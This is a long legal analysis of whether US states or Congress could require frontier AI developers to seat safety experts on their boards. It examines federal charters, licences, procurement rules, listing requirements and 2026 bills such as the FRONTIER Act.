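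A condition is much more likely to be upheld if the state could have imposed the same rule directly. The court in *Sobieski* relied on *Watson v. Employers Liability Assurance Corp.* (1954), in which Louisiana admitted foreign insurers only if they agreed that injured people could sue them directly. The US Supreme Court upheld the condition because Louisiana had a legitimate interest in people injured there. Putting a board rule in a licence therefore gives a state a stronger way to enforce it, but does little to settle whether the state may make the rule.

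### Does registering to do business count as consent?

A corporation chartered elsewhere normally has to register with a state before doing local business there. California could try to provide that any developer that registers also agrees to its board rules. *Mallory v. Norfolk Southern Railway Co.* (2023) gives this idea some support. Robert Mallory, a former railroad worker, sued Norfolk Southern in Pennsylvania over cancer that he blamed on his work in Ohio and Virginia. The railroad was then chartered and headquartered in Virginia, but under Pennsylvania law a company that registers in the state agrees that people can sue it there over events anywhere. Five Justices held that this did not violate due process.

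*Mallory* would help California answer a developer's complaint that it never really agreed to the rule. But Norfolk Southern consented to a court's power to hear a case, and consenting to another state's rules for electing directors is a much larger concession. Justice Samuel Alito, whose vote Mallory needed to win, also suspected that Pennsylvania's law violated the dormant Commerce Clause, because the state had little interest in a dispute with no connection to it. California has a stronger interest in a developer based in San Francisco, but the Commerce Clause question would remain.

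Registration also has practical limits. Many states' registration statutes expressly disclaim power over the internal affairs of foreign corporations, so their legislatures would have to amend them first. And a state generally cannot require a company to register if it engages only in interstate commerce. In *Allenberg Cotton Co. v. Pittman* (1974), the Supreme Court held that Mississippi could not refuse to enforce a Tennessee merchant's contract on the ground that the merchant had not registered. A developer with offices in California is doing local business there, but one that only sells access to its models over the internet from another state could argue that its business in California is purely interstate.

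### A licence to train or deploy frontier models

Suppose California required a licence either to train frontier AI models or to release them to customers, and granted it only to companies with two safety experts on their boards.

A developer could easily avoid a licence to train models by running the training in data centers outside California. The state could extend the requirement to training directed by staff in California, but it would then be regulating computers in Texas or Ohio. A licence to deploy models is harder to avoid, since a developer that refused it would lose its California customers. *Ross* gives the state some support, because the Court let California ban the sale of pork from farms whose methods it rejected, including farms in other states.

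A deployment licence would face the same strong objection about inconsistent rules as a statute covering every developer that does business in the state. Losing access to California's market is also a far greater burden than paying a fine, and a judge would count that burden in Pike balancing. The licence would be more likely to survive a challenge if it applied only to developers with their headquarters or most of their research staff in California, and if the state gave them time to find directors before stopping sales.

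States sometimes use licences to control who owns or runs a company. North Dakota gave pharmacy permits only to pharmacists and to corporations in which pharmacists held most of the shares. The Supreme Court upheld that rule against a due process challenge in *North Dakota State Board of Pharmacy v. Snyder's Drug Stores* (1973). Casino regulators in Nevada and New Jersey vet directors of casino companies, including companies chartered elsewhere, and can force out people they find unsuitable. These examples make a qualification requirement for directors of AI developers seem less unusual. But the Court did not decide a Commerce Clause claim in *Snyder's*, and states have unusually broad power over gambling because they may ban it altogether.

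A deployment licence could also raise a First Amendment problem. Courts distrust laws that require official permission before someone may speak, especially if officials have wide discretion to refuse. Courts have not settled how far that principle protects the release of a language model. A fixed list of qualifications would be easier to defend than a power like Sobieski's to decide what is fair.

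### Can the state insist on safety experts when it buys AI?

California could buy frontier AI for its own agencies only from companies with two safety experts on their boards, while leaving developers free to sell to everyone else. A state that buys or sells goods is a market participant, and the dormant Commerce Clause restricts it much less than when it regulates. In *White v. Massachusetts Council of Construction Employers* (1983), the Supreme Court let Boston require that city residents make up at least half the workers on projects the city paid for.

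Boston's condition applied to the workers on its own projects, but a board rule would affect everything the supplier did. The Court has been less tolerant of conditions that extend beyond the state's purchase or sale. In *Wunnicke*, Alaska sold timber on the condition that buyers process it in the state before shipping it out. Four Justices concluded that Alaska was using its position as a seller of logs to regulate the separate business of processing them.

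The other limit is federal preemption. Wisconsin refused to buy from companies that had broken federal labor law three times in five years. In *Wisconsin Department of Industry v. Gould Inc.* (1986), the Court held that federal labor law preempted this policy, because Wisconsin was punishing companies for their conduct rather than protecting its interests as a customer. No federal statute now regulates the boards of AI developers as closely as federal law regulates labor relations, so *Gould* alone would not defeat California's rule. The case would seriously threaten the rule if Congress set national standards for developers.

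California could reduce both risks by tying the rule to what it buys. An agency that uses a frontier model to handle medical records has good reason to care whether anyone on the supplier's board can judge the model's safety. If the state also refused to buy ordinary office software from Microsoft because its board had no AI safety expert, the state's rule would look much more like Wisconsin's. Like the hypothetical statute, the rule would have to apply to the parent company's board.

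A procurement rule is legally safer than a deployment licence, but it gives the state less power over the company. If a developer earned $50 billion a year, a $100 million state contract would be 0.2% of its revenue, so it could decline to bid if it objected to the condition. A developer with no strong objection might accept, particularly if other states and large private customers asked for the same thing.

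## Could Congress require frontier AI developers to take a federal charter?

Congress could charter AI developers itself and so avoid the dispute over one state's power to regulate another state's corporations. It has chartered corporations since 1791, but it has never made ordinary businesses take a federal charter. The Constitution probably allows Congress to require one, if the drafters are careful about who picks the directors.

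### Where Congress gets the power

The Constitution does not mention corporations, but Congress chartered the Second Bank of the United States in 1816. Maryland taxed the bank's Baltimore branch, and in *McCulloch v. Maryland* (1819) the Supreme Court upheld the charter and struck down the tax. Chief Justice John Marshall reasoned that Congress may choose any appropriate means of using its constitutional powers, and that creating a corporation is one such means. The charter also set rules for the bank's board, under which the President appointed five of the 25 directors with the Senate's consent.

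In 1890 Congress chartered a company to build a bridge over the Hudson River between New York and New Jersey. A landowner challenged the company's power to take his property, and the Supreme Court ruled against him in *Luxton v. North River Bridge Co.* (1894), holding that Congress may create a corporation to serve commerce between states. Developers sell AI models in every state, so Congress could use the same power to charter them.

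The bank and the bridge company were new corporations whose founders wanted federal charters, but OpenAI and Alphabet already have Delaware charters. The nearest precedent for pressuring existing companies to switch is a tax. During the Civil War, Congress created a system of national banks, then taxed state banks' notes at 10% to drive the notes out of use. The Court upheld the tax in *Veazie Bank v. Fenno* (1869), and many state banks switched to federal charters.

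*Hopkins Federal Savings & Loan Association v. Cleary* (1935) is a less helpful precedent for Congress, because the Court held that Congress could not let Wisconsin savings associations convert to federal charters against the state's wishes. The decision predates the Court's much broader modern view of the commerce power, and Congress could avoid the problem anyway by leaving each developer's Delaware charter in place and forbidding the company to train or sell frontier models without also holding a federal charter.

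### What a federal charter changes

If the United States grants the charter, federal law governs who may sit on the board, even under the internal affairs doctrine. The dormant Commerce Clause would not prevent this, because it limits only the states. If a developer also kept its Delaware charter, federal law would override Delaware law wherever the two conflicted.

But a federal charter does not automatically come with a complete body of corporate law. In *Atherton v. FDIC* (1997), federal regulators had sued former directors and officers of a failed federally chartered savings bank. The Supreme Court declined to create a federal standard of care and applied state law, subject to a minimum standard that Congress had enacted. Congress would therefore have to write any board requirements for AI developers into the statute.

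### Board rules for banks and a satellite company

National banks are the main working example of a federal charter. Congress normally requires them to have between five and 25 directors. Section 72 of the federal banking code requires every director to be a US citizen, and a majority to have lived for at least a year in the bank's state or within 100 miles of its office. The Comptroller of the Currency, who charters national banks, can waive the residence rule entirely and the citizenship rule for a minority of directors.

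These rules concern directors' loyalty and local ties, not their knowledge of banking. Federal regulators deal with competence separately, and can reject a new director at a troubled bank for lack of experience. An AI law could similarly let an agency judge each candidate's safety expertise.

Congress designed a different kind of board in the Communications Satellite Act of 1962. The act authorized Comsat, a company that would raise private money to build a commercial satellite network. Comsat formally incorporated under the law of the District of Columbia, which Congress controls. Its original 15 directors came from three sources:

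- The President appointed three, with the Senate's consent.
- Telephone and telegraph companies that owned shares elected six.
- The other shareholders elected six.

Either group of shareholders could outvote the government's appointees with a few votes from the other group. Investors knew about the government's seats before they bought shares, so Comsat is a better precedent for a new AI company than for one with existing shareholders.

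### Earlier campaigns for federal incorporation

Presidents Theodore Roosevelt and William Howard Taft supported federal charters or licences to supervise large corporations. In 1910 Taft proposed a law that would let companies choose to incorporate federally. Many large companies disliked the supervision, while opponents of the big industrial trusts feared that a federal charter would shield the trusts from state law. Members of Congress who defended states' rights also objected. In 1914 Congress chose to regulate corporate conduct instead, passing the Clayton Act and creating the Federal Trade Commission.

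The idea returned in the 1970s, after investigators found that many companies had made illegal political payments. In *Taming the Giant Corporation* (1976), the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, with Mark Green and Joel Seligman, proposed compulsory federal charters for the largest companies. Each outside director would oversee a particular subject, such as employee welfare or consumer protection. That plan could easily include a seat for a safety expert.

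In 1974, William Cary, a former chair of the SEC, made the best-known academic attack on Delaware's corporate law. *Dormancy and Delaware* quotes his complaint that the drafters of a model corporate statute had "watered down" its terms to compete with Delaware's. Cary thought federal incorporation was politically unrealistic and instead proposed federal minimum standards for corporations that would keep their state charters. Ralph Winter, a law professor, replied in 1977 that competition between states helps investors because companies with bad rules have to pay more for capital.

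Business groups opposed Nader's plan, and narrower reforms reduced the pressure for it. In 1977, Congress banned bribes to foreign officials, and the New York Stock Exchange adopted a rule requiring independent audit committees.

### Warren's Accountable Capitalism Act

Senator Elizabeth Warren introduced the Accountable Capitalism Act in 2018. The Capital Research Center, a conservative group that criticizes the idea, calls it the highest-profile federal chartering proposal in recent memory. Warren's main concern was who benefits from corporate profits. Her office pointed out in a summary that the richest 10% of households own 84% of American-held shares.

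The bill would require American companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue to get a charter from a new Office of United States Corporations in the Department of Commerce. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, estimated that the bill would cover 3,500 companies. Directors of these companies would have to consider employees, customers, suppliers and communities as well as shareholders.

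Employees would elect at least 40% of the directors, or at least four on a board of nine. A state attorney general could ask the federal office to revoke a company's charter for repeated and egregious illegal conduct. Revocation would take effect after a year, giving the company time to ask Congress to save it.

Warren's bill never became law. According to the bill tracker LegiPlex, it returned in the 2023–2024 Congress as S. 5493.

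### A version for frontier developers

Warren's bill is a useful template because it makes the charter compulsory and covers existing companies. The table shows how a drafter could adapt each main clause to frontier AI.

| Clause | Warren's bill | Version for frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Revenue above $1 billion | Revenue above $500 million, and a model trained with more than 10^26 operations |
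| Federal office | Office of United States Corporations | The same office, with staff who can evaluate AI models |
| Directors' duty | Consider everyone the company affects | Put safety first in decisions to train or release a model |
| Board seats | Employees elect at least 40% | At least two independent directors have AI safety expertise |
| Insiders' shares | Directors and officers must hold shares for five years, and for three years after a buyback | No rule |
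| Political spending | 75% of directors and 75% of shareholders must approve it | No rule |
| Penalty | Revocation after a year | Removal of directors first, revocation as a last resort |

The new coverage clause would reduce the number of companies covered from thousands to a handful. It uses California's definition from SB 53. A bipartisan House draft uses the same revenue threshold, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

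The change to the board seats is the most important. Employees of an AI developer may know more about its models than anyone else, but many own shares in the company and would profit from a quick release. Warren's rule would let them elect four of nine directors without ensuring that any of the four understood safety. A drafter could combine the two ideas by letting employees elect one of the safety experts.

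Reserved seats could also weaken an existing safeguard. Suppose Anthropic had nine directors, five of them chosen by its Long-Term Benefit Trust. If Congress added three seats for other people to fill, the trust would choose only five of twelve directors and lose its majority. The statute could prevent this by letting the trust fill the reserved seats with people who meet the federal qualifications.

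Revoking a company's charter is too drastic to be the normal penalty. Congress could instead copy banking law, which lets regulators remove individual directors for serious misconduct. The act would also have to provide for a receiver, like the one that takes over a failed bank, to secure the models of any company that lost its charter.

### Jayapal's charter plan

On October 1, 2026, Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat from Washington, proposed federal charters specifically for AI companies when she released a framework for a National AI Charter Act. She modeled it on bank charters and on federal testing of nuclear materials and dangerous weapons, according to her office's announcement, *Jayapal Introduces Legislative Framework Establishing National Charter System to Rein in AI* (2026).

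Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes a proposal under which each company would reserve board seats for a technical safety specialist, a union representative and a public-interest advocate. An independent chief safety officer would report to the board. A new federal authority would charter companies worth less than $1 billion, but larger ones would need approval from Congress. Every charter would come up for renewal after ten years.

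Requiring Congress to approve each charter would be a serious weakness. Congress can grant a charter only by passing a law, which the President can veto. The Second Bank lost its charter after President Andrew Jackson vetoed the renewal in 1832. A frontier developer would face the same risk every decade, and politicians could use it to demand favors unrelated to safety, such as chatbot answers that favor them. An expert agency applying fixed criteria would give politicians fewer opportunities to make such demands.

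Jayapal uses "charter" to mean permission to be in the AI business. Her office promises that the plan would not replace state law, so companies could apparently keep their Delaware charters and hold the federal one as a licence. Congress would have much the same power over their boards either way, since it can override Delaware law.

The plan would regulate much more than boards. Jayapal wrote in The Capitol Forum's *AI Companies Should Need a Federal Charter to Operate* (2026) that AI risks come from market structures, surveillance and the profit motive, and that Congress should deal with them together. A company could own AI infrastructure or AI systems, but not both, and could not also run a search engine or a social network. Alphabet and Meta would have to separate their AI businesses. Jayapal confirmed at an event that Amazon would have to give up either its cloud infrastructure or its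 AI systems (Saxena, *Rep. Jayapal Proposes Glass Steagall-Style Split Between AI Infrastructure and Systems*, 2026). These terms would provoke much more opposition than three board seats.

Jayapal's framework is not yet a bill and does not define "AI company". Her party won both houses of Congress in November 2026, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. But ending debate in the Senate usually takes 60 votes, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. President Trump has publicly opposed legislative restrictions on the industry, according to Common Dreams' *Under Jayapal Bill, Every AI Company Would Need a Public Charter*. Not all Democrats want charters. Senator Maria Cantwell's framework relies on standards, testing and audits, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases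 Governance Framework for Frontier AI*.

### Would shareholders be entitled to compensation?

Shareholders bought their shares with the right to elect the whole board, and a federal charter would limit that right. They could not argue that Congress had unconstitutionally impaired a contract, the argument that won the *Dartmouth College* case, because that ban applies only to states. They would have to argue that Congress had taken their property, for which the Fifth Amendment requires fair payment.

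To decide whether a regulation takes property, courts usually weigh its cost to the owner, the owner's reasonable expectations and the nature of the government's action. A requirement to seat two expert directors would cost shareholders little. Shareholders might cite *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), in which the Supreme Court held that California had taken farmers' property by giving union organizers a right to enter their land. But the comparison is poor, because directors, unlike the organizers, manage the company and owe it fiduciary duties.

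A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, would give shareholders a far stronger claim. It would put the government on boards through ownership, without a federal charter. Companies with more than $200 million in revenue from AI would pay a tax in newly issued shares until a federal fund held half of every class. The existing shareholders of a $100 billion company would be left with shares worth about $50 billion.

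Sanders's supporters could reply that the bill imposes a tax, and courts rarely treat taxes as takings. But a demand for half of a company is far from an ordinary tax. At Anthropic, the fund would also own half of the class of shares that lets the trust choose most of the board, so the trust could no longer choose those directors alone. Roll Call (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass a Republican Congress.

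### Who may appoint the directors?

The Constitution's Appointments Clause controls how the government fills its own offices. The President appoints the most senior officers with the Senate's consent, and Congress may let the President alone, a court or a department head appoint lesser ones. The clause covers people who hold a continuing position and exercise significant federal authority.

A safety expert on the board who votes on a product launch exercises the company's authority, so the Appointments Clause probably would not apply. It probably would apply if the statute let that director order a company, on the government's behalf, to stop a release. Congress could avoid most of the difficulty by setting qualifications and letting shareholders elect anyone who met them. If it wanted government appointees, it could follow the Comsat act and have the President appoint them with the Senate's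 consent.

Sanders's bill is more vulnerable. Seven commissioners would vote the fund's shares and pick its directors, and the President would have to choose each commissioner from a list supplied by the Senate majority leader or the Speaker of the House. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court held that leaders of Congress could not appoint members of the Federal Election Commission. If a list had only one name, the leader who supplied it would effectively be appointing the commissioner.

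### When does a developer become part of the government?

The Constitution's guarantees of free speech and due process restrict the government, not private companies. Courts apply them to a private body only if it is a "state actor", meaning that its conduct counts as the government's own. Having federal directors on its board could make a developer a state actor.

The leading case is *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation* (1995). Amtrak, the national passenger railroad, refused to display an artist's political billboard in New York's Penn Station. Congress had declared in Amtrak's statute that the company was not a government agency, but the Supreme Court held that it was part of the government for First Amendment purposes. The Court relied on three facts:

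1. Congress had created Amtrak by a special law.
2. Amtrak served government objectives.
3. The government had permanent authority to appoint a majority of its directors.

A general requirement that shareholders elect two safety experts to the board would not meet the third condition. If the President appointed three of nine directors, much as he appointed some of Comsat's, the government's appointees would still be in the minority. If he had permanent authority to appoint five, and Congress had chartered the developer individually, a court would probably treat it like Amtrak.

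A user could then claim that a chatbot's refusal to write a racist pamphlet was government censorship, or demand a hearing before the company closed their account. The company might have to justify some of its safety filters in court as restrictions on speech.

Sanders's fund is harder to classify. Congress would not have created the companies, but the fund would hold half of the votes and could elect the entire board if even a few other shareholders didn't vote. The American Action Forum, a think tank that criticizes the bill, also warns that putting federal representatives with the same goals on the boards of rival companies could lead to the coordination that the Clayton Act's ban on shared directors is meant to prevent. The bill forbids the commission to coordinate the companies' competitive conduct, but the think tank doubts that anyone could enforce this. The public could benefit from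 a shared policy on dangerous models, but not from one on prices.

Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, propose open public ownership, with the two companies becoming public agencies if investors abandon them. Constitutional limits would then clearly apply. Anthropic's share sale three months later showed that investors had not abandoned it.

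### Would companies lose Delaware's law?

A federal corporate code would start with hardly any of the precedents that make Delaware's law predictable, so companies might wait years to learn what the code's terms meant.

Federal regulations let a national bank adopt Delaware's corporate law for questions that federal banking law does not answer. An AI statute could give federally chartered developers the same option, or it could leave their Delaware charters in place and add only the board requirements. Either way, Delaware's precedents would continue to govern most disputes.

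Congress could also make the federal charter optional, as the law professor George Dent proposed for corporations generally in *For Optional Federal Incorporation* (2010). An optional charter would avoid most arguments about takings and compulsion, since each company would have agreed to the terms. But the developers least interested in safety would have the least reason to apply, so Congress would have to offer something valuable, such as protection from conflicting state AI laws. If the reward were large enough to attract every developer, the public might give up more than it gained from two board seats.

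### Could developers move abroad?

According to the American Booksellers Association, Harvard economist Jeffrey Miron objected to Warren's bill, arguing that heavier burdens would encourage companies to leave the country and take jobs with them. An AI developer could more easily put itself under a foreign parent company than move its researchers and data centers abroad.

Congress could respond by requiring a charter from anyone who sells frontier models in the United States, as Jayapal proposes. Few developers would give up the American market to avoid seating the two required directors. Congress would still have to decide which company in a corporate group needed the charter. If only the American subsidiary needed one, the safety experts would sit on its board while the foreign parent's board made the important decisions. If the parent needed one too, Congress would be setting board rules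 for a corporation that another country had chartered, and that country could object just as Delaware objects to California.

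## Can federal law reach the board without a federal charter?

Congress can make rules for a company's board without chartering the company. It can add its own requirements to those of the chartering state, as it has done for investment funds since 1940 and for listed companies since 2002. Federal agencies have much less freedom. Courts have twice stopped the SEC from regulating corporate governance without clear permission from Congress, and none of the main AI proposals of 2026 clearly gives an agency that permission.

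### Independent directors at investment funds

A mutual fund usually has no staff of its own. An outside firm, the adviser, sets up the fund, chooses its first directors and charges it fees for managing the money. The adviser wants high fees and the shareholders want low ones, so directors who work for the adviser are badly placed to negotiate the fees.

The Investment Company Act of 1940 limits "interested persons", mainly people with ties to a fund's adviser or management, to 60% of the fund's board, so a board of nine must have at least four independent directors. A majority of the independent directors must also approve the adviser's contract.

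The funds are corporations or trusts under state law, and that law still governs whatever the act leaves open. In *Burks v. Lasker* (1979), shareholders sued a fund's adviser and several directors over a bad purchase of a railroad's debt, and the independent directors wanted to drop the case. The Supreme Court held that state law decides whether directors can do so, as long as that law does not undermine the federal act.

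In 2004 the SEC tried to go further by exempting funds from some of the act's bans only if 75% of their directors, including the chair, were independent. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, held in *Chamber of Commerce v. SEC* (2005) that the SEC could set these conditions, because the act deals directly with conflicts of interest in how funds are run. But the court struck the conditions down in 2006 because the SEC had not properly examined their costs.

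### Audit committees at listed companies

Congress reached a much larger group of companies with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which it passed after the Enron scandal. Section 301 works through the stock exchanges:

1. Congress ordered the SEC to write a rule on audit committees.
2. The SEC's rule forbids exchanges to list a company that does not comply.
3. To comply, a company needs an audit committee made up entirely of independent directors. They may take no fees from the company except their pay as directors, and may not be affiliated with it.
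4. If a company falls short, the exchange gives it a chance to fix the problem and then must delist it.

The committee hires, pays and oversees the outside auditor. It must have a way to receive anonymous complaints from employees about accounting, and it can hire its own advisers at the company's expense. Section 407 also requires the company to disclose whether the committee includes a financial expert and, if not, why.

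Congress could adapt all of this to AI by replacing the auditor with an outside evaluator of models and the financial expert with a safety expert. It might have to leave out the option to explain, though, because the First Amendment limits when the government can compel companies to give opinions about AI risk.

By December 2026, section 301 covered six of the seven developers listed earlier. The latest is Anthropic, whose shares began trading on Nasdaq on November 19, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Its Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors, and Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a controlled company, meaning one holder or group has more than half of the votes for directors. That status excuses Anthropic from the nominating committee rule and from having a majority of independent directors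 or an independent pay committee, but Nasdaq cannot excuse it from section 301, which Congress enacted.

The SEC gives newly public companies time to make their audit committees independent. Anthropic needed one independent member at the start, needs a majority within 90 days, and must have a fully independent committee within a year, by about November 2027.

A listing rule would not reach OpenAI, because its shares are not listed. At the beginning of 2026, it would also have missed Anthropic and xAI. Developers have raised enormous sums privately, so one that did not want a safety committee could delay going public. Congress could avoid this problem by applying the requirement to every company that meets a threshold for computing power and revenue, listed or not.

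### Why an agency needs clear words from Congress

In *Santa Fe Industries v. Green* (1977), minority shareholders challenged in federal court a merger that Delaware law allowed. Santa Fe owned 95% of Kirby Lumber, a Delaware corporation, and Delaware let a parent with at least 90% of a company's shares buy out the rest without a vote. Shareholders who disliked the price could ask a Delaware court to set a fair one. Santa Fe offered $150 a share. The minority thought the shares were worth at least $772, and sued under the SEC's main anti-fraud rule instead of asking the Delaware court to set the price.

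The minority shareholders argued that a majority owner commits fraud if it uses its power to buy out the minority at an unfair price. They did not claim that Santa Fe had hidden anything. The Supreme Court disagreed because the statute behind Rule 10b-5 covers only manipulation and deception, and a fully disclosed low price is neither. The Court was also reluctant to "federalize" a large part of corporate law without a clear sign that Congress wanted this. But it accepted that state law governs internal affairs "except where federal law expressly requires certain responsibilities of directors", so Congress can set such responsibilities if it does so expressly.

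The D.C. Circuit applied similar reasoning to the SEC in *Business Roundtable v. SEC* (1990). The New York Stock Exchange had been preparing to relax its rule of one vote per share. In 1988 the SEC responded with Rule 19c-4, which barred exchanges from listing a company that reduced its existing shareholders' voting power, for example by issuing new shares with ten votes each. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 lets the SEC change exchanges' rules to further the act's purposes, and the SEC argued that fair shareholder voting was one of those purposes.

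The court struck the rule down. It read the act's voting provisions as covering the information shareholders get and the procedures for collecting their votes, not how many votes each share carries. If a general aim such as fair voting were enough to authorize a rule, the court reasoned, the SEC could also require independent directors or particular board committees, and so build a federal corporate law with "access to national capital markets as its enforcement mechanism". Twelve years later section 301 did use market access in this way, which is lawful because Congress enacted it.

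The most recent case concerned a rule written by Nasdaq. It required most listed companies either to have at least two diverse directors, one a woman and the other a member of a racial minority or an LGBTQ person, or to explain why they did not. The SEC approved the rule in 2021. The Alliance for Fair Board Recruitment, which also challenged California's diversity laws, took the SEC to the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. In December 2024 the full court vacated the approval by nine votes to eight.

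The SEC may approve an exchange's rule only if it is designed to serve the purposes of the 1934 act, such as preventing fraud and protecting investors. The SEC argued that many investors wanted to know about diversity on boards. The majority replied that the act does not entitle investors to whatever information they want, and that a disclosure rule needs a real connection to the problems Congress was trying to solve. It also applied the major questions doctrine, under which an agency must point to clear authority from Congress before it claims a power of great economic or political significance. The eight dissenters stressed that Nasdaq is a private company and that the SEC has only a limited role in reviewing an exchange's own rules. Nasdaq did not seek further review.

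The majority did not decide whether the rule was discriminatory, so its reasoning could also be used against rules that have nothing to do with race or sex. If Nasdaq required AI developers to have two safety experts on their boards, the SEC could argue that a catastrophic accident would wipe out shareholders' money, a closer link to investor protection than it had in the diversity case. But the rule's main purpose would be to protect people who own no shares, and a company based in Texas, such as SpaceX, could challenge the SEC's approval in the Fifth Circuit. Congress could remove the problem by enacting a few lines like those in section 301.

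### A privacy committee by consent

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the law against unfair and deceptive business practices, changed Facebook's board through a settlement in 2019. The FTC had alleged that Facebook broke a 2012 order by misleading users about their control over personal data. The company, now called Meta, agreed to pay $5 billion and accept a new 20-year order. A federal judge approved the settlement in April 2020.

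The order required a new privacy committee of the board:

- Every member had to be an independent director who could understand compliance programs and privacy policies.
- An independent nominating committee chose the members.
- Only a supermajority of the board could dismiss one, according to the FTC's announcement.
- The committee had to meet regularly with an outside assessor, without management present.

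These terms were meant to limit Mark Zuckerberg's control over privacy decisions. He also had to certify every quarter that the company was complying, and could face penalties for a false certification.

The order is the closest federal precedent for requiring safety-qualified directors at an AI developer, because it set qualifications for some directors of an existing Delaware corporation. Its legal weight is limited, however, because no court had to decide whether the FTC could impose such a committee on a company that refused. Facebook admitted none of the FTC's allegations except the facts needed to give the court jurisdiction, but it gave up its right to appeal or to contest the order's validity.

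In a contested case, an FTC order must be reasonably related to the violation. If a developer had lied about its safety tests, requiring a committee to oversee testing would probably meet that standard, though a judge might prefer a simple ban on further lies. The FTC also has to find a violation first, so it cannot use this method on a developer with a clean record. Two of the five commissioners voted against the Facebook settlement despite its privacy committee, partly because it left the company's business model and Zuckerberg's power largely intact.

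### The Great American AI Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act on June 4, 2026. The draft would require the largest developers to publish a safety framework that covers subjects including internal governance, and to hire an independent verification organization to assess their safety practices every six months. The government would license the verification organizations but not the developers. The draft contains no rule about who sits on a developer's board.

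In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) calls the draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but identifies a gap in enforcement. A developer could be fined for refusing to hire an auditor or open its records, yet might not have to act on the auditor's criticisms. If an auditor found that a board did not understand the risks it was approving, the directors could apparently continue as before.

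In return for these duties, states could no longer enforce laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models. According to Broadband Breakfast, both the audits and the main restriction on states would end after three years unless Congress renewed them. The Future of Privacy Forum expects the restriction to most affect the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Trahan's office also named two other California laws, one requiring summaries of training data and part of one on watermarks for AI-generated content. Bullock doubts that courts would apply the restriction only to the frontier laws, because no existing statute uses the phrase "specifically regulating" in this way.

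The sponsors later divided the draft into separate bills for different House committees. None had reached the House floor by September 17.

### The FRONTIER Act

The safety provisions became the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on July 23 as H.R. 9925. Its two main categories of companies are large and very large frontier developers. A large developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the previous three years. For a very large developer, the thresholds are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending.

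The bill would require large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and hire an outside auditor every year. Very large developers would also need a licensed verification organization, which would report on them at least every six months. The verifier would examine "governance policies and practices" and could recommend changes to them. If it recommended a board safety committee, the developer would have 14 days to describe its response, and the verifier would then have seven days to judge whether the response was adequate. The bill would also require the Commerce Department to write rules on when corrective action is mandatory, but does not make clear whether those rules would bind developers or only verifiers.

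The bill has no requirement about board seats, but it would have the Commerce Department set minimum standards for safety frameworks, including the "internal governance practices" that put them into effect. If the department relied on that phrase to require two safety experts on every board, a court would probably find, after *Business Roundtable* and the Nasdaq case, that the phrase does not grant so large a power. The sponsors could settle the question by stating in the bill what the department may require of boards.

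Two of the bill's provisions come closer to licensing. One would bar a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file, and the other would make it owe $10,000 for each day it violated this ban. But this is still registration, because a developer registers by filing the form and paying a fee, and officials have no discretion to reject a complete filing.

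The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order could last up to 45 days, and a final order 90 days at a time. A company that disobeyed could owe up to $10 million per violation per day. Developers would not need permission before starting the kind of activity these orders could stop.

As introduced, the bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, third-party audits and incident reports. The word "new" is ambiguous and could leave in place duties that states had already imposed, although Trahan's office had said the three states' frontier laws would become federal law.

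That part of the bill is changing. On November 19 Trahan released a summary of a revised version with "floor preemption", which would leave stricter state laws in force and displace weaker ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). She had not released the full text by November 29. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him. The bill will expire with the current Congress in January 2027 if it hasn't passed.

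### Warner's bill and OpenAI's blueprint

Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act, S.5061, is mainly about national security. According to the law firm King & Spalding's analysis, *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), the bill would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to a frontier model at least 21 days before releasing it and to enter the model in a public register. The fine for withholding access would be at least $100,000 a day.

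The NSA could offer guidance but could not block the release or order changes. The law firm calls this a mandatory checkpoint without a formal licensing regime, which seems right. In its analysis, the firm mentions no rule for company boards and no clause overriding state law. The bill would create an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board, but this is a government body that would develop tests to decide which models the law covers.

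OpenAI published its own plan, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), on June 2. It proposes annual outside audits of developers' safety practices and "governance structures." The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an office in the Commerce Department, would eventually have to evaluate the most capable models before release. The center could recommend safeguards but not approve or block a model, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model. OpenAI wants Congress to override state laws that address the same frontier safety risks but leave states free to legislate on subjects such as child protection and electricity.

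| Proposal | Company boards | Licence or audit | State laws it would override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, June draft | No rule on seats; frameworks cover internal governance | Audits by licensed organizations | Laws specifically regulating model development, for three years |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | No rule on seats; verifiers assess governance | Audits, registration and emergency suspensions | New duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reports |
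| Secure AI Act | No rule in King & Spalding's analysis | Registration and NSA access before release | None in King & Spalding's analysis |
| OpenAI's blueprint | No rule on seats; auditors examine governance | Audits and government evaluations | Laws on the same frontier safety risks |

### What would happen to a state board rule?

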